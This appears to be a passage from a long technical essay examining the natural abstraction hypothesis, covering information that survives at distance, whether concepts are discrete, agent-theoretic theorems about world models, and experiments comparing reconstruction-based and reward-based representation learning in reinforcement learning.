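Researchers who study complex systems already draw a similar curve. In *An Information-Theoretic Formalism for Multiscale Structure in Complex Systems*, Allen, Stacey and Bar-Yam (2014) define the scale of a behaviour as the number of components that take part in it. Their *complexity profile* gives the amount of information at each scale and above. A hundred separate coins have 100 bits at scale 1 and none at any larger scale. If the coins are glued together so that they all show the same side, they have one bit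 at every scale from 1 to 100. The two profiles add up to the same total, so a system can have large-scale behaviour only if it has less small-scale variety. This kind of scale doesn't measure distance, because a hundred components may sit side by side on one chip.

For distance, consider two imaginary systems of ten bits each. Every bit has a range ℓ, and its chance of travelling a distance r is e^(−r/ℓ). Anyone who looks for the bit at that distance can tell whether it arrived, so the information that survives is

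I(r) = Σ e^(−r/ℓᵢ)

In the stepped system, five bits have a range of 1 millimetre and five have a range of 100 metres. In the sloped system, each range is ten times the one before, from 0.01 millimetres up to 10 kilometres.

| Distance | Stepped system (bits) | Sloped system (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 mm | 9.5 | 8.3 |
| 1 mm | 6.8 | 7.3 |
| 1 cm | 5.0 | 6.3 |
| 10 cm | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 1 m | 5.0 | 4.3 |
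| 10 m | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| 100 m | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| 1 km | 0.0 | 1.3 |
| 10 km | 0.0 | 0.4 |

The stepped system has a plateau from about a centimetre to several metres. The sloped system loses roughly one bit for every tenfold increase in distance, and no distance stands out.

The difference matters because any practical summary needs a tolerance, as the line of copyists showed. Suppose one observer ignores a bit once its chance of arriving falls below 10 per cent, and another ignores it below 1 per cent. The first drops the bit at 2.3 times its range and the second at 4.6 times. In the stepped system, both keep the same five bits at every distance from 5 millimetres to 230 metres. But if a sloped system had 100 bits for every tenfold increase in distance instead of one, their lists would differ by about 30 bits. The lists of two agents with the same tolerance would also differ by about 30 bits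 if one worked at twice the distance of the other.

Both occur in real matter. An atom is tens of thousands of times as wide as its nucleus, and chemists can treat the nucleus as a point with a charge and a mass. A heap of broken rock, by contrast, may contain pieces of every size from dust to boulders.

Wentworth measured the surviving information in a simulated network with random connections. Two distant regions of 110 variables each shared only about 3 to 10 dimensions of information, depending on how one counts. This supports the claim that summaries are small, but finding steps would require repeating the measurement at many distances.

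### Whether concepts can shade into one another

Wentworth holds that natural abstractions form an approximately discrete set, so a mind may have the concept "tree" or lack it, but no second natural concept lies arbitrarily close to "tree". People who know a lot about snow may distinguish many kinds, but he expects each kind to be a separate concept, with no ambiguity about which one a speaker means. This would help explain how people can learn a word from a few examples.

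A reader objected with the example of compressing a photograph of a dog to a palette of 100 colours. The best palette changes slightly with the error measure, the algorithm, the dog and the camera angle. Concepts might likewise shift slightly with a mind's values, senses and training.

Wentworth replied with a picture of points in six clumps, arranged in three columns and two rows. He said that different algorithms will draw the edges of the clumps in slightly different places, but they will find six clumps, two rows, three columns, or perhaps one big clump, and not a continuous series of groupings in between.

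Both examples are sound, and they differ because the clumps have gaps between them and the colours of a dog's coat mostly don't. The clumps also raise a problem for the idea of a single sequence of summaries. Suppose the columns are 10 centimetres apart and the rows are a metre apart. As an observer's view gradually blurs, she will see six clumps, then two rows, then one clump. She will never see three columns, because a blur strong enough to merge the rows has already merged the columns. She could find the columns only by ignoring height, as she might if her senses didn't register it. Groupings can therefore be discrete without forming a single order from fine to coarse.

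In *Take 4*, Steiner (2022) worries that there may be too many natural abstractions, possibly even a continuum. People describe one another in several ways, more than one of which includes something called "human values". He argues that if any of these concepts is natural, nearly all of them may be. *Contra Steiner on Too Many Natural Abstractions* replies that naturalness comes in degrees, and that a concept is more natural the more strongly efficient learners favour it. Ranking concepts this way would help if one scored far above its neighbours. But if naturalness varied gradually, neighbouring concepts would have nearly equal scores, and small differences between learners could change which came first.

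### Magnets that mostly agree

Even if levels are distinct, an agent has to combine them. She observes one small part of the world in detail, updates her large-scale summary, and later uses that summary to predict details elsewhere. This is practical only if, given the summary, the details in each place depend directly only on nearby details. Otherwise, she would have to model the whole world in detail to predict any small part of it.

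Wentworth examined this requirement in the Ising model, a simple model of a magnet. Each point on a grid holds an atom whose state σ is +1 if it points up and −1 if it points down. Neighbouring atoms have less energy when they agree. At temperature T, the probability of a whole arrangement is proportional to a product over all pairs of neighbours:

P(σ) ∝ ∏ e^(Jσᵢσⱼ/T)

where J is the strength of the attraction. Each factor involves only two neighbours, so anyone who knows the four atoms around a given atom learns nothing more about it from the rest of the grid. At low temperatures most atoms point the same way. Someone who sees one patch can then make a good guess about a patch far away, so the majority direction is a long-range signal.

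Learning a fact about the whole grid could destroy this local structure. For example, if we learn that the number of atoms pointing up is even, each atom's direction depends on all the others, because the count must stay even. Wentworth argued that learning the majority direction does not have this effect.

Let M be the sum of all the σ's. At low temperatures, the probability distribution of M has two narrow peaks, one at a positive value and one at a negative value. Learning that the majority points up removes the negative peak. Wentworth gets almost the same result by multiplying every probability by e^(M/ν) and rescaling, with ν much larger than the width of a peak but much smaller than the distance between the peaks.

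In a grid of a million atoms, the peaks might be at plus and minus 900,000, each about a thousand wide. If ν is 30,000, the extra factor e^(M/ν) varies by only a few per cent within a peak, but it is e^60, or about 10^26, times as large at the positive peak as at the negative one. It effectively eliminates the negative peak and barely changes the shape of the positive one. Because M is a sum, the extra factor is a product of separate factors e^(σᵢ/ν), one for each atom, so the new distribution still factors over the same grid, as it would under a very weak magnetic field.

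This is a proof sketch, without a precise statement of how good the approximation is. It requires two peaks that are far apart compared with their width. Wentworth thinks the method will extend to many other systems with a similar separation of scales, and that systems without one will need a different structure.

The argument also covers only two levels, single atoms and the whole grid, whereas a sequence of summaries has levels in between. Physicists often create these by dividing the grid into blocks and replacing each block with its average or its majority direction. They want the blocks to obey local rules of their own, but van Enter's *The Renormalization-Group peculiarities of Griffiths and Pearce* reviews proofs that for many such schemes no reasonable local rules exist. *Regularity Properties and Pathologies of Position-Space Renormalization-Group Transformations* proves this at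 low temperatures for several schemes, including averages over blocks with an even number of atoms along each side.

This happens because, for certain arrangements of blocks, the atoms inside them can still line up with one another over long distances. A distant change can then influence a block through these hidden atoms, even if every visible block in between stays the same.

These arrangements are very unusual, and mathematicians have tried to rescue the method by excluding them. One example van Enter describes also supports Wentworth's approach. It keeps only a spaced-out sample of the atoms in a slice of the grid. The sample obeys one set of local rules if the majority points up and another if it points down, but a mixture of the two cases obeys no local rules. So knowing the long-range signal, here the majority direction, can restore local structure. It isn't always enough, because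 block averages can lack local rules even in a strong magnetic field, where the majority direction is certain. Each system has to be checked to see whether its middle levels can be used on their own.

### Something is natural at every distance

Wentworth's focus on distant variables stopped people from choosing questions to suit a map, but allowing every radius brings back some of that freedom. The position of one atom in a brass key affects the atoms next to it, so it belongs in fᵣ(X) when r is small enough. Almost any variable is then natural at some radius, so it is nearly trivial to claim that a human concept summarises what matters at *some* distance.

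The requirement still excludes a lot of combinations. An agent has 1,024 ways to choose which of ten bits to keep. Only 11 of these are far summaries in the sloped system, because a summary drops its bits in order of range. The stepped system has only three, which keep all ten bits, the five long-range bits, or none. Wentworth, in *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, adds that people can choose which chunks of the world to summarise, and that some choices give much smaller summaries than others.

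Jansma and Hoel (2025), in *Engineering Emergence*, give another reason to think that good levels are rare. They treat each way of grouping a system's states as a possible scale, and score it by how well the current group determines the next one. Their score is equivalent to

CP = [H(E) − H(E | C)] / log₂ n

where C is the current group, which an experimenter sets at random, E is the next group, and n is the number of groups. Imagine a lamp with two shades of red and two of green. It never changes colour, but at each moment it picks one of that colour's two shades at random. The full description with four states scores 0.5. Grouping the states by colour scores 1, because each colour always leads to itself. If each group contains one red shade and one green shade, the score is 0, because the current group gives no information about the next.

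The researchers then asked which groupings contribute something, meaning that they score higher than every finer grouping they build on. In one system with five states, only five of the 52 possible groupings did, and the researchers also designed systems in which only one of 877 did. Even in simple systems, the contributions could come mostly from coarse groupings, mostly from fine ones, or from the whole range. When the researchers grew networks of 40 states, they could move from one pattern to another by changing how strongly new states tended to connect to well-connected ones.

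These results come from small systems whose transition probabilities the researchers knew exactly, and their scales are groupings of states, not distances. The score also rewards compactness. The lamp's colour carries one bit about the next moment, the same as the full description, and scores higher only because n is smaller. That is a good reason to prefer the colour, but it doesn't show that the colour causes anything that the four states don't.

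Real agents create a harder problem for the reply, because they don't always discard the shortest-range information first. A locksmith remembers the cuts on a key and ignores the colour of the door. At ten metres, the far summary contains the colour but not the cuts. At a millimetre, it contains both, along with scratches, rust and dust. No radius picks out exactly what she keeps. A small radius includes the information she needs, but she must still use her goals to select it.

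### Leaks between levels

The 0s and 1s in a computer's memory seem to form as distinct a level as anything people have built. *Software in the natural world* (2024) describes such levels in terms of *causal closure*. Roughly, a level is causally closed if someone who knows its state can't predict what it will do next any better by also looking at the levels below. On this account, a system runs software if it has a large-scale level that is causally closed with respect to those below it.

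The row hammer attack breaks this closure. In the first chips that researchers attacked, flipping a bit in a neighbouring row took more than a hundred thousand accesses to one row within the 64 milliseconds between refreshes. Ordinary programs rarely access a row that often. An attacker who flips the right bit can take control of the computer, so a leak of charge across a tiny fraction of a millimetre can affect people on another continent.

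A defender can answer that a level only has to hold under the conditions that agents normally meet, and that engineers can restore it by refreshing the cells more often. Both points are fair, but they make the plateau depend on what nearby agents can and want to do. Once somebody can act on the lower level, everyone who relies on the upper one has a reason to learn about the lower. For example, chip designers now have a concept of row hammer because they need to defend against attackers who exploit it.

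Cracks connect scales even without an attacker. For a crack of length a whose tip has radius ρ, a standard formula puts the stress at the tip at about 1 + 2√(a/ρ) times the stress on the whole object. For a scratch one millimetre deep with a tip one nanometre in radius, that is about 2,000 times. A gentle pull on a scratched windowpane can therefore break a few atomic bonds, then the next few, until the pane splits.

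Engineers can usually predict when a crack will spread if they know its length, the load and a single number for the toughness of the material. A pane of glass with a scratch a hundred times shallower than another pane's can withstand about ten times the stress. The toughness of glass depends on its atoms, but an engineer can use the number without tracking them. So scales can affect one another strongly even when a short summary of one is enough to make predictions at another.

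Turbulence is a harder case because no gap separates the large eddies from the small ones. In a turbulent wind, large eddies break up into smaller ones until the air's friction smooths them out. The ratio between the largest and smallest sizes is roughly Re^(3/4), where Re, the Reynolds number, compares the wind's momentum with its friction. If Re is 10^8, the ratio is a million, so the eddies may range from a kilometre down to a millimetre. A glider pilot and a gnat in the same wind might both distinguish steady currents from jitter, but they would draw the line at very different sizes, and nothing in the air makes either line correct.

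### A patchwork of theories

Some critics of convergence go further and doubt that the concepts at different scales form one sequence. They see physics as a patchwork of theories, each valid at its own scale, and argue that moving between scales can replace one set of concepts with another instead of merely blurring it. The philosopher Robert Batterman has studied such cases, including caustics, the bright lines that sunlight makes on the floor of a swimming pool.

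If a physicist treats light as rays, she calculates infinite brightness along the lines where the rays focus. If she treats it as waves, she gets finite brightness, with fine fringes near those lines. The fringes shrink as the wavelength gets shorter, but their overall pattern follows the shape of the rays, so she needs ideas from both theories to understand them. The critics conclude that a mind that has learned the concepts of one scale won't necessarily arrive at those of another.

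This conclusion is compatible with much of the reply, which already gives each scale its own concepts. It also doesn't change the mathematics of the far summaries. A complete description of the light waves still determines the brightness everywhere, so the fine summary contains the coarse one. But a mind with all that information may still lack a useful concept of a ray, and one that has kept only the coarse summary can't recover the fine one. Agents at different points along a single sequence of summaries may therefore not understand each other.

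### Agents at the same scale

The reply does show that close-range concepts can be as objective as the concept of pressure. Two cooks who have never met can both discover the soft-ball stage, because boiled sugar feels much the same between anyone's fingers.

But Wentworth's original claim was stronger. It held that very different minds would share concepts because the same information reaches all of them from afar. With a separate summary for every radius, this is true only of agents that act at the same scales. Where the world has steps, those scales can differ considerably. In the stepped system, an agent working at two centimetres would keep the same five bits as one working at two metres. On a slope, even a twofold difference in scale may lead agents to sort things differently. A machine that etches circuits a few nanometres wide and a person who uses the finished phone could agree about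 what a phone is, even if most of the distinctions the machine uses in its work had no counterpart in the person's mind.

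## A fixed set of concepts from which goals choose

Wentworth can accept that the circuit-etching machine and the phone's owner need different distinctions, and still hold that both draw them from a single set. On this view, the world determines which concepts are available, and a mind's goals determine only which of them it learns. A cook and a surgeon, for example, would learn different concepts from the same set.

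### Claims about the set

In their 2023 review, Chan, Lang and Jenner split the idea of convergence into smaller claims, including these:

- *Subsets.* Most minds learn some part of one fairly small body of information. Different people might keep track of a gear's speed, mass or temperature, but nobody tracks the path of one of its atoms.
- *Discreteness.* The set consists of separate concepts that don't shade into one another.
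- *Learnability.* A general mind can learn any concept in the set when it needs to. Someone who has never seen snow has no concept of it, but would pick it up from very few examples.

The subsets claim by itself implies little agreement between minds. If the set holds a million concepts and two minds each learn 10,000 of them at random, they will have about 100 in common, or 1 per cent of what each knows. Real minds don't choose at random, and most should learn the most widely useful concepts. But the reviewers noted that without learnability, a machine could use only natural abstractions and people might still understand none of them.

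Objections to the hypothesis threaten different claims:

| Objection | Claim it threatens |
|---|---|
| A spider has no concept of Bulgaria | None, because each mind learns only part of the set |
| Concepts at nearby scales can shade into one another | Discreteness |
| A locksmith needs 12.9 bits that never reach the street | Subsets, if the set contains only far summaries |
| Agents that differ only in their goals form unrelated concepts | Subsets, unless a small set can contain both concepts |
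| A concept may require too many others first | Learnability |

### Thirty-six pixels

The online essay *Abstractions are not Natural* argues that minds share concepts almost entirely because the minds themselves are similar. It describes a game on a board of 6 by 6 pixels, each black or white. A player sees the whole board, moves a cursor one pixel at a time, and can flip the colour of the pixel under it. After a million steps, the player receives a score and the board resets to a random pattern.

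Agent A gets a point for each black pixel in the top half and each white pixel in the bottom half. Agent B gets a point for each white pixel on the outer rim and each black pixel in the inner 4-by-4 square. The agents are otherwise identical, including the limit on their program length. Without that limit, an agent could store a separate rule for each pixel and would not need concepts. With the limit, according to the essay, A should form the concept "top half" and B should form "rim".

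These two concepts are unrelated. Ten of the 18 pixels in the top half are on the rim, and so are ten of the 18 in the bottom half. Knowing which half a pixel is in therefore doesn't help predict whether it is on the rim, and the mutual information is zero.

Wentworth replied that finding agents with different goals that don't converge would be one of the clearest ways to refute the hypothesis. But he added that the goals must reward fairly general abilities and the agents must acquire them. A fully general agent needs nearly all the natural abstractions in its surroundings, so two such agents will share nearly all of them. Narrower agents like A and B use only some of them, and not necessarily the same ones. He accepts that a mind could manage without natural abstractions by simulating everything in detail, but expects this to take exponentially more computation or data.

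We can test this reply by giving one agent many goals. An agent playing for both A's points and B's must distinguish four groups of pixels, the rim and the inner square in each half. Each further goal that assigns every pixel a random target colour splits the groups again. After 14 random goals, there is at least a 96 per cent chance that every pixel is in its own group. *Temporally Abstract Bisimulation in Learned World Models* (2026) describes a trained model whose groupings also depend on its goals. At best, the model learns one way of grouping situations that works for every goal in the training set.

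In this game, broadly competent agents do have to share many concepts, as Wentworth expects. But they agree because they have stopped abstracting and all use the same 36 separate pixels.

This happens because the game has no noise and no distance. Each pixel keeps its colour until a player flips it, so a summary of what matters later has to include all 36 bits. Pixels don't affect one another, so a summary of what one pixel tells you about distant pixels is empty. Either way, there is no small set of concepts from which goals could choose. The game shows that not every possible world has such a set, but Wentworth claims only that most physical systems do.

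A small change to the rules supplies one. Suppose that every 100 steps, each half of the board turns entirely to whichever colour has the majority there. If a referee counts the points just after one of these changes, only four boards are possible:

| Top half | Bottom half | A's points | B's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | White | 36 | 18 |
| White | White | 18 | 20 |
| Black | Black | 18 | 16 |
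| White | Black | 0 | 18 |

Now both agents need to track the majority in each half, and they differ only in which majorities they prefer. All that remains of B's interest in the rim is a slight preference for white. But if the referee counts the points just before a change, B has time to turn the inner square of a white board black, which takes fewer than 40 steps. B can then score 36, and it needs the concept "rim" to do this. Wentworth's reply works when an agent's success depends on what survives the noise, but not when the agent can act and collect its reward before the noise arrives.

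A commenter pointed out that putting the two agents on the same board would also make them share concepts. Each then has to predict the other, so A has a reason to learn "rim" and B to learn "top half". This is a fair counterexample to the essay's claim that agents need similar goals to share concepts. Sharing a board also creates a new concept, "contested". A and B want different colours for 18 of the pixels, so those would keep flipping while the other 18 settled. An onlooker might find "contested" more useful than "rim" or "top half", although neither agent would have needed it when playing alone.

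### A goal that arrives late

Wentworth's argument that general agents need most of the set draws on a theorem from his essay *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*. In 1970 the cyberneticists Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a paper titled *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. Wentworth objects that they proved only that a regulator which is as successful and simple as possible always responds to the same state in the same way. A regulator that did the same thing in every state would meet that condition. They also defined success as making the outcome predictable, so, as one reader pointed out, a street cleaner who reliably let the rubbish pile up could count as a good regulator.

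Wentworth's version, which he calls the Gooder Regulator Theorem, adds a delay. An agent first receives some data X about the state S of a system and stores a memory M. Later it receives Y, which determines what game it is playing, and it chooses an action using only M and Y. The theorem has four conditions:

1. The agent makes the best possible choices on average.
2. X arrives before Y, so the agent has to store something.
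3. Storage is costly, so M holds no more than those choices require.
4. The possible games are varied enough. Whenever two values of X imply different probabilities for S, at least one game has different best actions for them.

It follows that

M(x) = M(x′) if and only if P(S | X = x) = P(S | X = x′)

If two observations imply the same probabilities for S, the best action is the same in every game, and storing the difference between them would waste memory. If they imply different probabilities, then by the fourth condition there is a game in which confusing them would lead to a worse result. This proves that the memory must contain exactly the information X gives about S.

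Suppose an agent glances once at a random pixel board. If it knows that someone will ask how many pixels in the top half are black, it can store just that count, which takes about 3.1 bits on average. If the question could be about the colour of any pixel, the agent must store all 36 bits.

In the conversation with Soto, Wentworth gave the example of a game whose players find out late what counts as winning. Until then, it helps them to gather resources, information and general-purpose tools. He concluded that an agent with this sort of goal will learn many natural abstractions, because they are likely to be useful whatever the goal turns out to be.

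The theorem requires the agent to keep everything that X reveals about S, whether or not that information is relevant at a distance. Distance affects what the agent must keep only through the choice of S. For example, if S is the state of a gas an hour from now, the agent needs to store only pressure, volume and temperature. An agent that looks once, waits a long time and can't look again therefore needs the kind of summary Wentworth describes.

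But some close-range detail lasts for years without spreading anywhere. A locksmith who has measured a hundred locks, and might have to open any of them next month, must remember about 1,290 bits that affect nothing in the street. If she can measure each lock again when the job comes in, she doesn't have to remember those bits, but she still needs the concepts of a pin and its height to know what to measure.

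### What competence forces an agent to know

Richens and colleagues prove that competence at long sequences of subgoals requires an accurate model of what each action does. This theorem seems to support Wentworth more directly. It assumes a world with finitely many states and fixed transition probabilities, in which the agent always sees the current state and can get from any state to any other.

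The proof uses bets about whether an action in a given state will produce a given result. The agent must try the action n times, returning to the state each time. Its first move commits it to getting the result either at most r times or more than r times. A perfect agent bets on "more" when r is low and "at most" when r is high, switching near the median number of successes. If it switches at about 30 out of 100 tries, the action produces that result about 30 per cent of the time.

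In the theorem's error bound, deeper goals (longer sequences of subgoals) can make up for less competence. An agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible agent needs goals about ten times as deep for the same guaranteed accuracy. Even for a perfect agent, the bound allows large relative errors on rare events. If a key snaps on one turn in a thousand and the longest sequences have 101 subgoals, the bound allows an error of 0.0045, more than four times the true probability. Guaranteeing an error of at most a tenth of that probability would take sequences of about 200,000 subgoals.

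The theorem doesn't apply to short-sighted agents because they only have to rank their actions. If one key opens the door 60 per cent of the time and another 50 per cent, an agent that cares only about the next moment picks the first. It would make the same choice if the figures were 99 and 1 per cent, so we can't infer either number from its choice.

Real agents are rarely competent at every goal. Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random world with 20 states and five actions, and all of them failed completely at some goals. The average error of the recovered model still fell as the agents mastered deeper goals, roughly in proportion to 1/√n for goals with n subgoals. In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) proves a version of the result that needs only good average performance. But if an agent falls short of the best possible performance by 5 per cent on average, the guaranteed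 limit on the error never drops below 5 percentage points, however deep the goals.

*Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) trained an agent to move the fingertip of a simulated two-jointed arm, using only four goals about the fingertip's position. The paper then recovered an accurate model of how the arm moves from the agent's estimates of each action's value. A policy trained inside this model did almost as well as possible on three tasks. This supports Wentworth's view that narrow goals can require general knowledge, at least when one mechanism serves all of them. *World Models in Pieces* (2026), however, argues that general agents are typically near-optimal only at critical steps, such as bottlenecks that many plans pass through. Elsewhere, an agent's behaviour may fit several models of the world equally well.

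None of these results determines how finely an agent divides up the world, because the researchers choose the states before they prove or measure anything. Suppose we describe a house by whether its door is locked or open, and one available action is to phone a locksmith. A tenant who is competent at long sequences of goals about the door must know how often a call gets it open. If we instead describe the door by the heights of the pins in its lock, a competent locksmith must know which movements lift which pin. Both satisfy the theorem without needing each other's knowledge.

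*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* proves a version of the theorem in which an agent that sees nothing must still know the transition probabilities, because its goals refer to the true states of the world. If its goals referred only to its observations, it could be optimal without knowing anything about the world behind them.

A model of transitions also differs from a set of concepts. Agents A and B could both know that the flip action changes the pixel under the cursor and still group the pixels in unrelated ways.

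Nayebi comes closest to a proof that concepts converge. Under some further assumptions, two agents that do almost perfectly on the same family of tasks must distinguish the same situations wherever the differences affect their decisions, though they may label them differently. But he points out that no such theorem can guarantee that an agent draws distinctions its goals never test. Wentworth expected agents to agree because they live in the same world, but Nayebi's result relies on their having the same tasks.

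### Bee dances and tall towers

Wentworth told Soto that people can learn basically any natural abstraction when they need it. If an AI came to care about some pattern of "molecular squiggles", he expects he could understand the AI's concept of that pattern once he paid attention to it.

Honeybees dance to tell one another where to find flowers. Researchers have worked out what the dances mean, which is good evidence that humans can learn a concept that belongs to a very different kind of animal. But as *Abstractions are not Natural* points out, this took years of study by people who had set out to understand bees. Other people live near bees all their lives without learning the code. The example is therefore poor evidence that different minds come to share concepts without trying to.

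A reader of the conversation with Soto objected that Wentworth had treated two abilities as one. When people learn a concept for their own purposes, they know what they want it to help them predict or do. When they try to understand another agent's concept, they may also have to work out its purpose. That concept may also depend on layers of other concepts. Nobody can learn the surgeon's "critical view of safety" from a few photographs without already knowing about ducts, the liver and what happens when a surgeon cuts the wrong thing.

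Such towers can be large. If every concept rests on three simpler ones and the tower has five levels below the top, a learner may need 363 other concepts first, which would take over a month at ten a day. In real towers, many concepts share prerequisites, so there are fewer to learn, and good teachers speed up the learning. But nobody has written a textbook for the concepts that a machine forms during training, and a machine that learns much faster than people do could build towers that no human has time to climb, even if each step might be learnable. Chan, Lang and Jenner allow for something similar when they note that larger minds may track more detail than people can handle.

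Wentworth's best answer is that minds should learn the most broadly useful concepts first. He expects a capable AI to track the general properties of people because people affect so much of its environment. This fits the Chicago tree experts, who largely agreed about which species belong together, although the maintenance workers also had a category of "weed trees". The pattern suggests that minds share a core set of concepts and add others that depend on their work. The theorems don't settle how large that core is, which is an empirical question.

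### The concepts agents have and the stock they draw from

The reply that goals only choose from a fixed set of concepts changes the hypothesis from a prediction of which concepts a mind will have, given its surroundings, to a claim only about which concepts are available.

In 2021, Wentworth predicted that people's concepts are exactly the summaries of what matters far away. In his reply to the pixel game, he keeps this prediction for highly capable, general agents, nearly all of which he expects to use natural abstractions. For limited agents, including people, he makes only the weaker claim that their goals choose from a fixed set of concepts. *Abstractions are not Natural* offers a still weaker claim, that the world contains an objective set of abstractions that most minds never learn. It notes that anyone who fell back on this claim and still wanted to predict convergence would have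 to prove separately that this set is the most useful one.

An agent that lacks a natural concept is evidence against the prediction reading but not the stock reading. To refute the stock reading, a critic has to find a concept that is useful to some agent but missing from the stock, so its defenders must specify in advance what the stock contains. They can use distance to do that, but distance no longer limits the stock much if they add a summary for every radius to include the lock's code and the cook's "soft ball." On the pixel board, there are about 34 billion ways to divide the pixels into two groups. If the stock grew to include all of them, it would fit any agent and predict nothing about it.

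Engineers who hope to find familiar concepts inside a network need the prediction to hold. If only the stock reading holds, people could in principle learn whatever concepts the network uses, but engineers would also need to know the machine's goals and what it could sense and change to work out which concepts to look for.

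## What networks trained to act keep and discard

Whether engineers find familiar concepts inside a network may depend on what its designers trained it to do. Some networks learn by predicting what their cameras will record, others by choosing actions that earn reward. Experiments that change only the training objective suggest that the two kinds keep different information, and that this difference matters a good deal to the natural abstraction hypothesis.

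### Rebuilding the picture or predicting the reward

Many programs that learn to act build a *world model*, a network that predicts the result of each action. An encoder turns the camera image into a short list of numbers, called the code, and the model predicts how the code will change. In Dreamer, a widely used program, another network tries to rebuild the image from the code. Training reduces errors in both the rebuilt image and the predicted reward, so the code has to record whatever fills much of the picture, even if it has no effect on the reward.

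The alternative is to stop rebuilding the image and keep only what affects reward. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, defined one version of this. Take a policy π and a function v that gives the value of each state. A model then implies that acting from state s is worth

T_π v(s) = E[r + γv(s′)]

where r is the next reward, s′ is the next state and γ is the discount for delay. Two models are *value equivalent* for a set of policies and a set of value functions if they give the same answer for every combination of the two.

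Suppose a lever opens either a red room or a blue room with equal probability. The red room is worth 10 to the person pulling the lever, and the blue room is worth nothing. A model in which the lever always opens a green room worth 5 is value equivalent to the truth for her. It would mislead a friend who cares only about the green room, because the real lever never opens it.

Each new value function rules out some of these false models. For a world with |S| states, |A| actions and known rewards, Grimm and colleagues prove that requiring a model to be right for m independent policies and k independent value functions leaves at most |S|(|S||A| − mk) dimensions of its transition probabilities free. In a world with 100 states and four actions, if four policies cover all the actions, ten value functions leave at most 36,000 of the 39,600 dimensions free, fifty leave at most 20,000, and a hundred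 leave none. An agent with only a few goals can therefore plan perfectly well with a model that is mostly wrong, but one with enough different goals needs the true model, much as Wentworth expects of general agents.

The researchers also tested models too small to describe their worlds completely. Planning with value-equivalent models produced better policies than with models fitted to predict every transition, and the advantage was greatest when the models were most restricted.

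Bisimulation, the top rung of the ladder of state abstractions, merges states that bring the same rewards and lead to equivalent states. Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*, turned this rule into a distance that a network can learn. They trained an encoder so that the distance between the codes of two images matched

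difference in reward + γ × distance between the predicted next codes

Two views of a road that differ only in their clouds bring the same reward and lead to equivalent views, so the network should encode them the same way.

### A cheetah in front of a film

Zhang and colleagues tested their method, DBC, on simulated bodies such as a running cheetah, with only pixels as the network's input. The background was either plain, filled with coloured circles moving like ideal gas molecules, or natural video. With plain backgrounds, a method that reconstructs images generally scored best. With video, DBC did substantially better than the other methods tested, including a version of the same network trained to reconstruct the image.

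On a simulated motorway with 20 other vehicles, DBC drove 179 metres on average, compared with 123 for a program that learned directly from pixels and 107 for DeepMDP, an earlier method that predicts rewards and its own next code. Each average comes from only a few training runs. DBC gave similar codes to a dark wall, a bright car and a truck on the right-hand side, because hitting any of them would be equally bad for the driver. People have separate concepts for walls and trucks, and a network that had to do more than stay on the road would presumably need them too.

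Later work has found more fault with DBC than with the idea behind it. *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2025) compared seven methods across 370 combinations of task and noise, and DBC consistently came last. It also found that grey video backgrounds, which much of the earlier work had used, were hardly more difficult than plain ones. Rescaling the codes to a standard size made a large difference, raising DBC's score in one noisy running task from 24 to 343 and DeepMDP's from 348 to 776.

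To find out what was removing the noise, Luo and colleagues trained separate encoders on one objective at a time. Encoders that learned only the bisimulation distance filtered out less noise than encoders that learned to predict their own next code, and adding reward prediction to self-prediction helped little. The noise in these tests was new at every step and therefore unpredictable, so encoding it would have made the next code harder to predict. This resembles Wentworth's account of why fine detail is lost at a distance, and it works without any reward. The same reasoning doesn't cover a film, in which each frame helps to predict the next. Even so, when the networks worked from pixels, fresh noise was the hardest background.

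Freed, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation*, used natural video, a moving camera and a body that changed colour. Their program, VIBES, learns a code that predicts the reward and the next code. During training, a second predictor receives the whole history of images. If it predicts the next code better than the model can from the current code, the current code has lost useful information, and training pushes the encoder to restore it. The table gives average scores, out of 1,000, on six tasks with videos not used in training.

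| Program | Average score |
|---|---|
| VIBES | 701 |
| VIBES without the second predictor | 606 |
| The VIBES network, reconstructing images instead | 417 |
| DreamerV3 | 277 |
| DBC | 68 |

The first and third rows use essentially the same network and the same kind of data, so most of the difference between them must come from the objective. But changing the objective didn't help on every task. On a walking task, reconstruction scored 639 and VIBES scored 574.

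VIBES ignores the film partly because Freed and colleagues add noise to its code, which limits how much the code can hold. They point out that the objective alone doesn't require discarding anything, since a code containing the entire history of images would also satisfy it. The reconstructing version had the same limit but kept different information.

In another of their experiments, a robot arm lifted a cube or turned a tap in front of one of 88 photographed rooms. For each moment in the cube task, the researchers found the five moments from other attempts with the most similar codes. In DreamerV3, 41 per cent of these came from the same room, compared with 8 per cent in VIBES and about 1 per cent expected by chance. Yet DreamerV3, which has 10.5 million parameters to VIBES's 3.3 million, did about as well at both tasks, so a large enough network can apparently retain information about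 the room without performing worse.

The rooms and films are easy to see from far away, so they are information at a distance in the ordinary sense, but a network trained for reward discards them first. In a task where a two-jointed arm has to reach a target, VIBES even discarded some information about the arm. Rotating the arm and target together about the centre doesn't change the best movement, and VIBES gave such arrangements similar codes, even though an observer could see which way the arm was pointing.

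An encoder that discards what its training task doesn't require may not work for other tasks. Zhang and colleagues trained an encoder on walking and successfully reused it for standing and running, but they expect it to fail at picking up objects, because an agent doesn't need to encode objects to walk. *StarWM* (2026) makes this dependence on the task explicit by defining the relevant part of an image according to whatever objective its user chooses.

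### Details too small for a pixel loss

Reconstruction can also lose things that an agent needs. Suppose an image has 64 by 64 pixels and the target covers four of them, each 100 brightness levels away from its surroundings. If the training loss is the sum of squared errors, leaving out the target adds about as much to the loss as getting every other pixel wrong by three levels. A network with limited capacity may therefore reach a lower loss by omitting the target and reproducing the background more accurately.

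To test for this problem, Morihira, Nahar and colleagues (2026), in *R2-Dreamer*, shrank the important objects in five control tasks, making a ball one twelfth of its usual size and a pole one twentieth of its usual width. They replaced DreamerV3's image reconstruction with an objective that matches the code to the encoder's features while keeping the features from duplicating one another. The new version did about as well as DreamerV3 on standard tasks and much better with the tiny objects. It lost much of this advantage when the researchers randomly shifted the training images, a common way of making networks less sensitive to irrelevant detail.

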